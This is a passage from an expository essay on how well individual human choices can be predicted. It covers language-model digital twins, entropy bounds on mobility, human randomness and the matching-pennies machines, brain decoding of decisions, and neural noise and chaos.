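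To see what the twins miss, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question from everybody's answer. If the average for "I enjoy exercise" is 4 and Maria says 3, her deviation is −1. Then they used the Twin-2K-500 participants' repeated answers, about four weeks apart, to divide the variation in these deviations into parts:

- 39% was noise, which changed from one occasion to the next.
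- 6% came from stable differences in how high or low people answer in general.
- 55% was stable and specific to the question. For example, somebody may like jazz more than most people do but dislike cilantro.

The twins' predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation in deviations, but a predictor with perfect knowledge of people's stable views could have accounted for 61%. The twins' predictions accounted for about a tenth of the question-specific part, compared with 58% for people's own earlier answers to the same questions. So most of the variation the twins missed came from people's stable views rather than from randomness.

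The prompt contained some information that the language model did not use. A simple regression that used the same records, and was trained on other participants' answers to each question, accounted for 15% of the variation. This was three times as much as the language model accounted for, but only a quarter of the possible 61%. The information needed to predict the rest may be missing from the records, or may be there in a form that neither method could use.

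The twins did far better on some topics than on others. On ten questions about support for government policies, the question-specific part they captured made up 13.4% of the variation. On 29 other questions it made up 0.4%, though people's answers there were almost as stable. Political opinions tend to go together, so knowing some of them helps predict the rest. This probably explains part of the Stanford-led team's success, since many GSS questions concern politics, religion and trust in institutions.

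Fine-tuning gave mixed results, which seem to depend on whether the model had trained on the questions it was tested on. Park and colleagues' model improved after training on other people's answers to the test questions. When the Columbia-led team fine-tuned a model on participants' old answers and tested it on new questions, its answers became about as varied as people's but captured less than half as much of the question-specific part as before. One version of Socrates, a model that other researchers fine-tuned on 170 social science studies, accounted for 7.6% of the variation in those studies but 0.7% in 40 studies it had not trained on.

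Someone who needs to know Maria's view of a higher fee should therefore ask her, even a month in advance. If that isn't possible, a twin is most likely to help when she has already answered questions on closely related subjects.

### Personality tests and human mistakes

Building digital twins from text that people have already written would save the time that interviews and long surveys take. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues tried this with Facebook posts in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026). They gave four language models a user's posts, had them complete a 60-question personality test as that user would, and compared the scores with the user's real ones.

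Giving the models the posts did not consistently improve predictions over giving them no text, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce the error. The models were most accurate for people near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or very low scores, the predictions often stayed close to the middle, or were accurate at one end and inaccurate at the other. The Fragile Families models showed the same pattern with grades.

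In a separate test, the researchers gave the models the person's personality scores instead of the posts. GPT-4's answers reflected the scores most clearly, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in inferring personality from Facebook posts. The models in this study are older than Opus 5.5, and a newer one might infer more from the posts.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several newer models on the 17 held-out tasks from Twin-2K-500. Accuracy was between 68% and 72%. Correlations across questions were medium to large, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than random matching.

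The twins also made too few human mistakes. The experiments had found 16 effects in the human sample, such as giving different answers to the same problem in different words, and the models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. About 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine in a scenario where the vaccine carries some risk, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of twins refused in the five models with reported figures. When people estimate the number of African countries, their estimates shift toward a number they have just seen, while several models nearly always gave the correct answer, 54.

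Choosing relevant information helped more than adding more of it. In predicting personality answers, twins given a selection of closely related facts did nearly as well as twins given everything the researchers had. However, even the best-informed twins failed a stricter test called metric invariance, which requires each question to reflect its trait as strongly in the twins' answers as in people's. More than half of the questions did not meet this requirement. A questionnaire that works for people may therefore measure something slightly different in their twins, and their scores are not directly comparable.

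### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

The twins above run on models that learned about people mostly from text. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Marcel Binz and colleagues, Nature, 2025) instead describes Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on what people did in experiments. The training dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text.

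Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, according to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary. The researchers scored it on participants who were not in the training data, so it had not just memorized their choices.

Predicting the choices of a new participant in an experiment is different from predicting what a known individual will do. Suppose Maria chooses between two slot machines 100 times in an experiment. Centaur's training data included nothing from her, but when it predicts her 50th choice, its prompt contains her first 49 choices and what she won. It can combine what thousands of others did in similar games with what she has just done. A good score shows that patterns learned from other people carry over to a new participant in the same kind of task. It doesn't show that somebody who had known Maria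 for years could use that knowledge to predict what she would do in a different situation, because the data mostly cover one experimental session per person.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tests Centaur without this running supply of real choices. Centaur was given the instructions for a task and then only its own previous choices, so it had to produce a whole session by itself. This is like forecasting a month's weather in one go, whereas Centaur's usual test is like forecasting each day after learning what happened the day before. The paper compares the simulated sessions with those of real participants and concludes that Centaur can't yet stand in for a participant.

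Other critics question whether Centaur explains anything. Pirolli and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, note that Binz's team originally presented it as the first true unified model of human cognition and tempered the claim on publication. They argue that Centaur models behavior without modeling the thinking that produces it. A gym may need only a prediction of who will come on Tuesday, but an explanation would help it judge whether that prediction will still hold if the price or opening hours change.

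Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the base model for their digital twins, giving it people's earlier answers and then the new Columbia questions. It did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that the cause may be the older Llama model it is built on, the way they formatted the data, or the unfamiliar questions, and they leave a thorough test to future work.

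## Predicting the next choice from past choices

Centaur used a participant's first 49 choices to predict the 50th. Some predictors use only a long record of one person's past behavior, such as their phone's locations or their plays in a game of heads or tails. From such a record, researchers can try to calculate how often the best possible predictor would be right.

### From a record to a maximum hit rate

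Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the next item in a sequence is. If each option comes up with its own probability p, the entropy is

S = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A person who always does the same thing has an entropy of 0, and a person who picks at random among 64 places has an entropy of 6 bits.

This formula ignores the order of events. If Maria strictly alternates between the gym and home, each has a probability of one half and the formula gives 1 bit. But where she was last night determines where she will be tonight, so her actual entropy, which takes her whole history into account, is 0.

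Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, turns the actual entropy into a maximum hit rate. If a person chooses among N options, no predictor that sees only the sequence can be right more often than Π, where

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

and H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). The first term is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The second is the uncertainty that remains when it is wrong, since the answer could then be any of the other N − 1 options.

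Suppose Maria spends 70% of her evenings at the gym and 10% each at home, at her mother's and at the cinema, in no particular order. The entropy of her choices is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 3.322 = 1.36 bits. Setting Π = 0.7 in Fano's formula gives 0.88 + 0.3 × 1.585 = 1.36, so the maximum accuracy is 70%. A predictor reaches it by always guessing the gym.

Now suppose she spends 70% of her evenings at the gym, 28% at home and 1% at each of the other places. Always guessing the gym is still the best strategy and is right 70% of the time. But her entropy is now 1.01 bits, and the formula gives a maximum accuracy of 81%. The formula is exact only when the remaining options are equally likely. Otherwise, its maximum can be higher than any predictor could achieve.

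### Where 50,000 phones were

In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), Song, Qu and colleagues applied this method to three months of phone records from 50,000 people who often made or received calls. They noted which phone tower, covering about 3 km² on average, each person was near in each hour. For a typical person, the location was missing for about 70% of the hours, so the researchers estimated what the entropy would have been with complete records. They checked the estimate on 100 people whose location they had for every hour, and dropped the 5,000 users with the most gaps.

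If people moved at random among the towers they visited, the typical entropy would be about 6 bits, equivalent to 64 equally likely places. The actual entropy was about 0.8 bits, equivalent to fewer than two places. Putting 0.8 bits and 64 places into Fano's formula gives a maximum prediction accuracy of about 93%. Most people's maximum was close to that, including those who regularly traveled hundreds of kilometers. Much of the predictability came from the order and timing of visits. When the researchers used only the share of time spent at each place, the maximum varied widely from person to person and was most often around 30%.

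The researchers calculated an upper limit of 93% on how accurately anyone could predict which tower a person would be near in the next hour. They had not made predictions with that accuracy, but their university announced the study under the headline *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (Northeastern University, 2010).

They also tested an actual prediction rule, which guessed the place where the person had most often been at that hour of the week. It was right about 70% of the time. Its accuracy rose to about 90% at night, when most people are at home, and was lowest around lunch and between 6 and 7 p.m. The rule doesn't need to know where the person was an hour ago, so it could also predict where they will be next week. The 93% applies only to a predictor that knows all the person's locations up to the present hour.

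Later researchers disagree about how high the maximum is and how it depends on the size of the places and the length of the time step, as *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) describes. If Maria changes places four times a day, guessing every hour that she is where she was an hour ago is wrong 4 times in 24 and right 83% of the time. With five-minute steps, the same kind of guess is wrong 4 times in 288 and right 98.6% of the time, although it still misses every move. Larger places also raise the accuracy, because a walk from the gym to a café near the same tower doesn't count as a move.

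Fano's formula can set the maximum too high, as in Maria's second example, but the usual way of estimating the actual entropy can make the maximum too low. Researchers measure how well a compression program can shorten the sequence, and *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) argues that this estimate approaches the true value very slowly. With short records, the entropy estimate tends to be too high, which makes people look less predictable than they are.

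A method that chooses only among the places a person has already been cannot predict a visit to a new one. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, a study that used precise location data from more than 400 people, found that new places and places visited only once were key limits on prediction accuracy.

### When people try to be random

People commuting to and from work are not trying to hide anything, but someone playing heads or tails for money has a reason to be unpredictable. Most people are bad at being unpredictable.

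The radio company Zenith hired Goodfellow for a show about telepathy, and he found he could predict listeners' guesses. When he asked people to make up the results of five coin tosses, 78% began with heads, according to Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014). Someone who knew nothing about a participant could therefore guess the first toss correctly 78% of the time by always guessing heads.

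*Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects* (Wagenaar, 1972) reviewed 15 experiments that asked people to produce random sequences. In all but one, the sequences deviated systematically from randomness. The most common error was switching too often. A fair coin switches sides on about half of its tosses and regularly lands the same way four or five times in a row, but people tend to break up such runs. In the exception, participants stamped X or O on cards. Wagenaar suspected that it was easier to keep using the same stamp than to pick up the other one, which may have offset the tendency to switch.

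The experiments had few other findings in common. They differed in the number of options, the speed and the length of the sequences, and Wagenaar thought that no two were properly comparable. People may make these errors because they can't remember enough of their previous answers, or because they have the wrong idea of what randomness looks like. In three studies that supported the second explanation, people shown finished sequences could not tell which were random and preferred those with too much switching. Another researcher reported that his participants could tell.

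A person's choices can look nearly random even if they have a strong tendency to switch. If Maria switches between two options 60% of the time, the entropy of her choices is 0.97 bits per choice, close to the maximum of 1. But someone who always guesses that she will switch is right 60% of the time.

Recent wins and losses also affect what people do next. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has just lost is more likely to switch throws, according to Poole's *Book review*, an article about William Poundstone's book on outguessing people.

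People can learn to produce more random-looking sequences. Neuringer (1986), in *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, asked students to type random sequences of two numbers. At first, everybody's sequences differed significantly from random ones. After the students got feedback on 5 or 10 statistical measures, those measures could no longer distinguish their sequences from a computer's. The sequences may still have had patterns that the measures missed. For example, as Wagenaar points out, somebody who recites the alphabet over and over uses every letter equally often.

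### Two machines at Bell Laboratories

In the 1950s, two engineers at Bell Laboratories built machines to exploit these patterns. The machines played matching pennies, in which each player secretly chooses heads or tails. A machine won if the choices matched, so it had to predict its opponent's choice.

David Hagelbarger called his machine SEER. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, describe how it worked:

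1. The machine noted whether it had won or lost the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won or lost the last play. These three facts define eight situations.
2. For each situation, it kept a counter between −3 and +3. The counter went up by one when repeating would have won and down by one when changing would have won. Because the counter stopped at 3, old plays soon lost their influence.
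3. It also recorded its last two results in each situation. If it had won both, it followed the counter. If it had won one, it followed the counter with odds of three to one. If it had lost both, it chose at random.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. It also used eight situations, but defined them by what the opponent had done. Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) reproduces the rules from his memo. Suppose Maria loses, changes her choice and loses again. If she responded the same way the last two times this happened, either by changing her choice or by repeating it, the machine predicts that she will do so again. Otherwise, it plays at random. It needs to store only two yes/no facts for each situation, or 16 bits in total.

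The engineers had the two machines play each other several thousand times, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues repeated the contest in software. They also wrote a program that finds the longest recent pattern of choices and results that has occurred before, and predicts that the same choice will follow again. The table shows the average scores over ten games, with the winner's score first.

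| Match | After 50 plays | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's machine against Hagelbarger's | 26.9–23.1 | 55.8–44.2 | 112.8–87.2 |
| Pattern program against Hagelbarger's | 27.2–22.9 | 54.6–45.4 | 112.6–87.4 |
| Pattern program against Shannon's | 28.6–21.4 | 57.3–42.7 | 113.7–86.3 |

Hagelbarger's machine led Shannon's in three of the ten games after 50 plays, but trailed in all ten after 100. Early in a game, the machines have too few past choices to work from to predict much.

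These are scores against machines, whose habits may be easier or harder to exploit than a person's. Breazu and colleagues also tried their program on a few people. It usually won, but they published no scores because the results varied so much from person to person. Poole writes that Shannon's machine "beat all comers". Better evidence comes from *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), in which 52 people each played 300 rounds against a program that combined several pattern counters with different memory lengths and favored whichever had recently done best. The program beat more than 95% of them.

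That doesn't mean it predicted 95% of their moves. In heads or tails, a predictor that is right 57% of the time wins about 97% of 200-play matches, because a small advantage adds up over many plays. Luck matters more in shorter matches. Someone guessing at random gets at least 55 out of 100 right about 18% of the time.

### Counting patterns by hand

A simple pattern counter is easy to run on paper. Suppose Maria tries to be random and produces these 15 choices:

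H T H H T H T T H T H H T H T

She switched 11 times out of a possible 14, compared with about 7 for a fair coin, and never chose the same side three times in a row. About 94% of the time, a fair coin tossed 15 times lands on the same side at least three times in a row.

The predictor looks at each pair of successive choices and counts what came next:

| Last two choices | Then heads | Then tails |
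|---|---|---|
| H H | 0 | 2 |
| H T | 4 | 1 |
| T H | 2 | 3 |
| T T | 1 | 0 |

Her last two choices were H T, which she had followed with heads four times out of five, so the predictor guesses heads.

Choosing the more common column in each row of the table would have been right for 10 of the 13 choices, or 77%, but this can overstate the method's accuracy because it tests the method on the same choices used to build the table. If each prediction had used only earlier choices, the method would have made seven predictions and got four right, or 57%. For the other six choices, it would have had no earlier example or a tie. Fifteen choices are too few to show whether Maria is predictable, though her switching suggests that she is.

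Predicting from longer patterns requires a longer record. There are four possible pairs of choices but 32 possible runs of five, and most of those runs would never have appeared in a record this short. For this reason, programs often combine short and long patterns. Satat and Raskar's *The Mind Reader Game*, an online version from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs several strategies at once, including some of Shannon's and Hagelbarger's, and combines them into one guess.

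### Why players should be unpredictable

The opening passage of LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* includes Shannon's remark that his machine played more like Edgar Allan Poe than like John von Neumann. Poe wrote a story in which a boy wins at this kind of game by working out what his opponent is thinking. Von Neumann, a founder of game theory, showed that a player who instead chooses heads or tails at random, with equal probability, wins half of the plays on average, however clever the opponent is. However, a random player cannot exploit the opponent's habits.

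Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. The probabilities need not be equal. In soccer, for example, most penalty takers shoot better to one side, called their natural side. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 penalty kicks for *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), and the table shows how often the players scored.

| | Goalkeeper dives to the natural side | Goalkeeper dives to the other side |
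|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to the natural side | 70% | 93% |
| Kicker shoots to the other side | 95% | 58% |

A penalty kicker who always chose the natural side would soon face goalkeepers who always dived there, and would score 70% of the time. A kicker who chooses that side at random 61% of the time scores about 80% of the time whichever way the goalkeeper dives, so knowing the percentage doesn't help the goalkeeper. The professionals studied chose their natural side 60% of the time and scored about equally often on both sides. Their previous kicks did not help to predict the next one.

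A predictor that always named the kicker's natural side would still be right 60% of the time. Its skill would be zero compared with always guessing the most common choice, and no predictor could use the kicker's past choices to do better.

Tennis players come close to the unpredictable play that minimax theory prescribes. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, Walker and Wooders (2001) found that top players won about as many points when serving to the left as when serving to the right, as the theory predicts. However, they switched sides more often than chance would, the same error that Wagenaar found in laboratory experiments. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) studied nearly half a million serves. Men's results matched the theory very closely and women's somewhat less closely, and higher-ranked players matched it better than lower-ranked ones.

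### Using a coin

People who can't choose randomly on their own can use a random device to choose for them. If Maria tosses a fair coin to choose between two gym classes, her choice has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, whatever she has done before. With two options, Fano's formula then gives a maximum accuracy of 50%. A predictor with access to her diary and a scan of her brain would do no better unless it also had some information about the coin.

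Knowing how a random choice is made can help someone predict it. Bartoš and colleagues (2023) recorded 350,757 coin tosses, and the coin landed on the side that had started facing up 50.8% of the time. Random numbers produced by software can be much easier to predict. Many programs calculate them from a starting number, called the seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the calculation can reproduce them. The LiteratePrograms version of Shannon's machine takes its seed from the clock, so somebody who knew the second at which it started could work out its random guesses. A hardware random number generator avoids this problem by measuring a physical process, such as electrical noise in a circuit, instead of using a seed.

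Tossing a coin makes only the choice Maria uses it for unpredictable. A predictor may still predict that she will toss it to choose between two classes but never to decide whether to go to work, or that she will toss again if she dislikes the result. Suppose a predictor correctly predicts what she does on 90% of evenings, and she starts using a coin on one evening in ten. Its accuracy on those evenings falls to 50%, but its overall accuracy falls only to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%.

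## Predicting a decision from the brain

A pattern counter uses only Maria's past choices to predict her next one. That choice also depends on the state of her brain just before she makes it, and neuroscientists can measure some of that state. Their experiments show how much a brain scan improves predictions today. The gain from a far better scan would depend on how noisy and chaotic the brain is, and researchers disagree about both.

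### Decoding a button press

Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, scanned people with fMRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, while they watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, participants pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. According to these reports, 88.6% of the decisions came within the second before the press.

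A pattern-recognition program learned which local patterns of brain activity tended to come before a left press and which before a right press. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, carried information about the choice 7 seconds before people said they had made it. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so the researchers put the true lead at up to 10 seconds. The program could also detect up to 5 seconds ahead that a press was coming, mainly from activity in regions that prepare movements.

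Guessing between two buttons would be right half the time. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a review of such experiments, puts the accuracy of the early predictions at 55–60%. A decoder that is right 60% of the time is a fifth of the way from chance to certainty, and removes only about 3% of the uncertainty, measured in bits. If somebody tends to switch buttons 60% of the time, their choices can be predicted equally well without a scanner. Soon and colleagues checked that their program was not picking up leftover activity from the previous press, but it would still be fairer to compare its accuracy with that of predictions based on a person's past presses than with chance.

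The 55–60% may also overstate how well a scanner predicts one press. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment on 12 people with a stronger magnet. For each five-minute run, their program had to label two patterns, one averaged over the left presses and one over the right. At the pace the researchers required, a run contained roughly 6 to 20 presses. Averaging reduces noise, so the program would probably do worse on a single press.

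Bode and colleagues excluded anyone who pressed one button more than twice as often as the other. Someone at that limit presses one button 67% of the time, so always guessing that button would be right more often than the predictions from the brain scans.

Electrodes inside the brain give a much clearer signal, though with less warning. Researchers recorded 1,019 neurons in twelve people. The activity of 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, was enough to predict a decision to move a finger with more than 80% accuracy, 0.7 seconds before the person reported making it. This shows that a decision is coming, but not which option the person will choose.

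According to the review *Free Will and Neuroscience*, Soon's group later decoded a more abstract choice, between two arithmetic operations on a pair of numbers, again a few seconds before people were aware of their choice. But these experiments all use choices that a person can repeat many times in one session. A decoder can't be trained to predict whether Maria will accept a job in another city, because there are no recordings from earlier occasions when she accepted or refused it.

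### A decision or a drift

Some neuroscientists have hoped to make better predictions from brain activity, because a decision seems to begin in the brain before the person is aware of it. In 1965, Kornhuber and Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that begins a second or more before a spontaneous movement. Benjamin Libet later found that it began at least 0.3 seconds before people felt the urge to move. If the build-up is a decision under way, detecting it would be enough to predict the movement.

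Schurger, Sitta and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed another explanation. In their model, activity in the motor system changes at each small step of time by this rule:

new level = old level + (drift − leak × old level) × time step + noise

Being told to move at some point creates the drift, which raises the activity to just below a threshold. The leak stops it from climbing further, and random noise pushes it up and down. When the noise pushes it over the threshold, the person moves. On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 0.15 seconds before the movement, which is also when people report feeling the urge to move.

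The build-up then comes from how researchers average their recordings. Suppose a river rises and falls at random and floods a town a few times a year. Averaged across floods, its level climbs smoothly in the days beforehand, because the average leaves out the days when the river rose almost as high and then fell again. Researchers who line up their recordings by the moment of movement likewise leave out the times when brain activity rose almost high enough to trigger a movement and then fell.

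Schurger and colleagues set the model's parameters to match how long people waited before moving, and the same parameters closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential (r² = 0.96). They also ran an experiment in which people had to press a button as soon as they heard an unpredictable click. The fastest responses followed a slow build-up of brain activity that began well before the click, apparently because the noise was already near the threshold by chance.

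If they are right, a predictor who sees the activity rise two seconds ahead learns only that a movement has become more likely. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared people who chose when to skip a waiting period with people who skipped on instruction. Before a self-chosen skip, recordings from different trials became more alike, which suggests some consistent preparation. *Probing for intentions* (2025) still describes the signal's meaning as contested.

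The model is about when people move, while the frontopolar signal is about which button they press. A similar process could still explain the 55–60% accuracy if a random lean toward one side arises early and later noise often reverses it. Soon and colleagues think instead that a network of brain regions begins to prepare the decision unconsciously. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because a blurred scan of a finished decision could also give 60% accuracy.

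### Noise in neurons

Both explanations leave open how much of the brain's activity is random. Neurons communicate through spikes, brief electrical pulses that occur when charged atoms flow through ion channels, which are protein pores in the cell's membrane. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* explains that heat makes each channel flip between open and closed at random. In a thick nerve fiber, the random flips of many channels average out, but in a fiber thinner than about 0.3 micrometers, one channel that opens by chance can set off a spike. Fibers much thinner than 0.1 micrometers would produce too many false spikes to be useful, and the thinnest fibers in any species are about 0.1 micrometers thick.

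Synapses, the junctions where a spike in one neuron releases chemicals that act on the next, are a larger source of randomness than ion channels. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* ranks random variation in arriving signals first and ion channels second. A spike often releases nothing. A model in *How To Record a Million Synaptic Weights in a Hippocampal Slice* uses a 40% chance of release for a first spike and 90% for a second one if the first failed, so at least one of two spikes gets through 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 94% of the time. According to *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, each release involves so few molecules that their randomness does not average out.

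The Fano factor measures how much a neuron's response varies when researchers repeat a stimulus. It is the variance of the spike counts divided by their average. If a neuron fires 2, 5, 5 and 8 times in four repeats, the average is 5, the variance is (9 + 0 + 0 + 9)/4 = 4.5, and the Fano factor is 0.9. A neuron that always fired the same number of times would have a Fano factor of 0, and one that fired at random moments at a steady average rate would have a Fano factor of 1. Some neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, have values of 1 or more, and others have values close to 0.

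A neuron can have a high Fano factor without being noisy. In the simulated network of *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the output neurons follow fixed rules with no randomness, yet their Fano factor is about 1.4, even when the network runs without outside noise. An experimenter who recorded only these neurons could easily mistake them for random ones.

Conversely, a neuron may seem noisy because it is responding to something the experimenter did not record. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) tracked exactly when a mouse's whiskers touched an object. The neurons' responses to touch varied less than random firing would, and often as little as whole numbers of spikes allow. In the first section's terms, the uncertainty about these cells looked aleatoric but was mostly epistemic.

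### Asking the same question twice

Psychologists can separate noise from hidden causes in decisions by showing a person the same stimulus twice. Suppose Maria looks at 500 pictures of gray speckle and says whether each one contains a faint pattern. Later, the experimenter shows her the same pictures again without telling her. If she makes the same mistake on a picture both times, something in the picture probably misled her, and someone who knew how she reads such pictures could have predicted it. If her answers differ, something inside her must have changed.

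A simple model turns the inconsistency into an estimate of her internal noise. Each picture gives her some evidence, which is the same both times, and her brain adds noise, which is new each time. Both follow bell curves centered on zero, and she says yes if the sum is positive. If ρ is the evidence's share of the total variance, then:

agreement between her two answers = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

If she agrees with herself on two-thirds of the pictures, ρ is 0.5, so the noise varies as much as the evidence. A predictor who knew what evidence each picture gave her would be right 1/2 + arcsin(√ρ)/π of the time, or 75%. As in the first section, this is higher than her agreement with herself. For yes/no questions with 79.5% agreement, the figure in the Stanford-led survey, these formulas give 85%, which is within the 79.5% to 88% range calculated there.

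The method counts the effects of everything that changed between the two showings as noise, including tiredness, practice and whatever Maria saw just before. Some of those changes are predictable, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit on real randomness, though it could be too low if she remembers her first answers and repeats them. Some neuroscientists argue that in complex tasks, most of the variation in people's behavior comes from the rough shortcuts they use to interpret what they see, not from noise. Errors from a fixed shortcut would repeat in Maria's second showing, so the method wouldn't count them as noise.

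### Chaos and the forecast-time formula

Noise too small to notice could still matter if its effects grew. In a chaotic system, they grow exponentially:

error after time t = initial error × e^(λt)

The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, says how fast. Solving for t gives the time until the error becomes too large to accept:

forecast time = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error ÷ initial error)

The length of the forecast depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so better measurement extends it very little. Measuring a million times more precisely adds ln(1,000,000)/λ = 13.8/λ to that length, however good the measurement was before.

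Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works this out for a ball that bounces between three round disks without friction. The disks have a radius R of 2 cm and stand L = 5 cm apart. Imagine two balls on almost the same path, a tiny distance d apart:

1. The disk's surface is curved, so the balls hit it at slightly different angles. The angles differ by at least d/R.
2. The bounce doubles the difference, so the balls leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R.
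3. By the time they have traveled 5 cm to the next disk, they are at least 2L/R × d = 5d apart.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce, and λ is ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce. Somebody who knows the ball's position to within 0.1 mm and can tolerate an error of 2 cm can forecast ln(200)/1.61 = 3.3 bounces. Knowing the position a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, extends the forecast to 11.9 bounces. Heninger concludes that nobody, however intelligent, could predict more than 12, because quantum mechanics rules out knowing the ball's position much more precisely without making its speed too uncertain.

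A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the unpredictability of an idealized table with no player doesn't show how well anyone can play. Heninger had partly answered this by noting that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps where its path is easy to predict. Someone predicting people's behavior can likewise stick to situations in which small differences die out.

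AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), which Heninger wrote with Aysja Johnson, collects measurements of how fast errors grow in nervous systems. The last column of the table applies the formula to these measurements. A millionfold improvement in measurement precision offsets about 20 doublings of the error.

| System | Time for an error to double | Gain from a millionfold better measurement |
|---|---|---|
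| Connected neurons in a guinea pig's brainstem | 5–10 milliseconds | 0.1–0.2 seconds |
| Human brain during an epileptic seizure | 0.3–0.5 seconds | 6–10 seconds |
| Heninger's pinball | 0.43 bounces | 8.6 bounces |

These are forecasts of detailed electrical activity, which may matter no more to a person's choice than the exact position of each air molecule matters to the pressure in a tire. A seizure is also a poor model of normal thinking. AI Impacts found that researchers disagree about whether the irregularity in ordinary scalp recordings is chaos or noise.

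Chaotic systems can be predicted over short periods. Gilpin (2023) tested 24 forecasting methods on 135 simple chaotic systems, and the best made accurate predictions for up to two dozen Lyapunov times (units of 1/λ). An error grows about 26 billion times over 24 Lyapunov times, so the methods must have had extremely precise data. Such precision is possible in data computed from equations but not in recordings from a living brain.

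Some systems may be harder to predict than the formula suggests. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* describes a second, lesser-known result by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. In some fluids with motion at many scales, forecasts have a maximum length that no reduction in the initial error can extend. This can happen when errors grow faster at smaller scales. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds ten minutes to the forecast, the next adds five, and the one after that adds two and a half. If each further improvement adds half as much as the last, the total gain stays below twenty minutes. In the table above, errors grow faster in a small group of neurons than in a whole brain, but whether the brain has such a maximum is an open question.

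### One extra spike

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) measured how a very small disturbance grows in a living brain. They recorded from neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that processes whisker touch, and found that one extra spike in one neuron caused about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. The extra spike also detectably increased firing in the local network.

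The extra spikes can't keep multiplying by 28, because activity would soon run out of control. But a small change can still alter which neurons fire and when, even if total firing returns to normal. The theory of chaotic cortical networks, which goes back to Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky in the 1990s, explains how this can happen without randomness. In their model, each neuron receives strong signals to fire and strong signals not to, which nearly cancel out. Its firing depends on the small difference between them, so a slight change in a few inputs can move or remove a spike, which then changes the inputs of other neurons.

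London and colleagues calculated that this sensitivity produces random voltage changes of 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts inside each neuron, which carry no information. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, rather than on the exact timing of spikes. A predictor could never track every spike, but it may not need to, because most individual spikes seem to be unimportant to how the brain works.

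AI Impacts concludes more strongly that completely predicting or controlling the dynamics of a human brain is impossible. Its survey found both chaotic and regular behavior in single neurons, small networks and sense organs, which often switched quickly from one to the other. It argues that a digital computer is predictable because its bits stay stable despite the random motion of atoms, and that the brain has no equally stable level between atoms and behavior.

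The evidence for this last step is thin. Much of it comes from squid, sea slugs and lobsters, sometimes under conditions far from normal life. AI Impacts also says that the brain's dynamics can be unpredictable within a second, apparently because the longest doubling time it found was about half a second. But in the formula, the length of a forecast also depends on how precisely the starting state is known, so a doubling time alone does not limit forecasts to one second.

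### Copying a brain

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, approaches the limit from the other end. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he asks whether a machine could scan a living person, without harming them, well enough to make a perfect copy. With such a copy, a predictor could simply watch what it did. If no such machine is possible, even in a million years, Aaronson thinks that a list of practical difficulties isn't a satisfying explanation and that some principle of physics must forbid it. He argues that such a principle would need all of the following to be true:

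1. The brain's behavior depends partly on quantum states. A machine could in principle copy anything else without disturbing it, while physics forbids copying an unknown quantum state.
2. Chaos amplifies these tiny states until they affect what the brain does.
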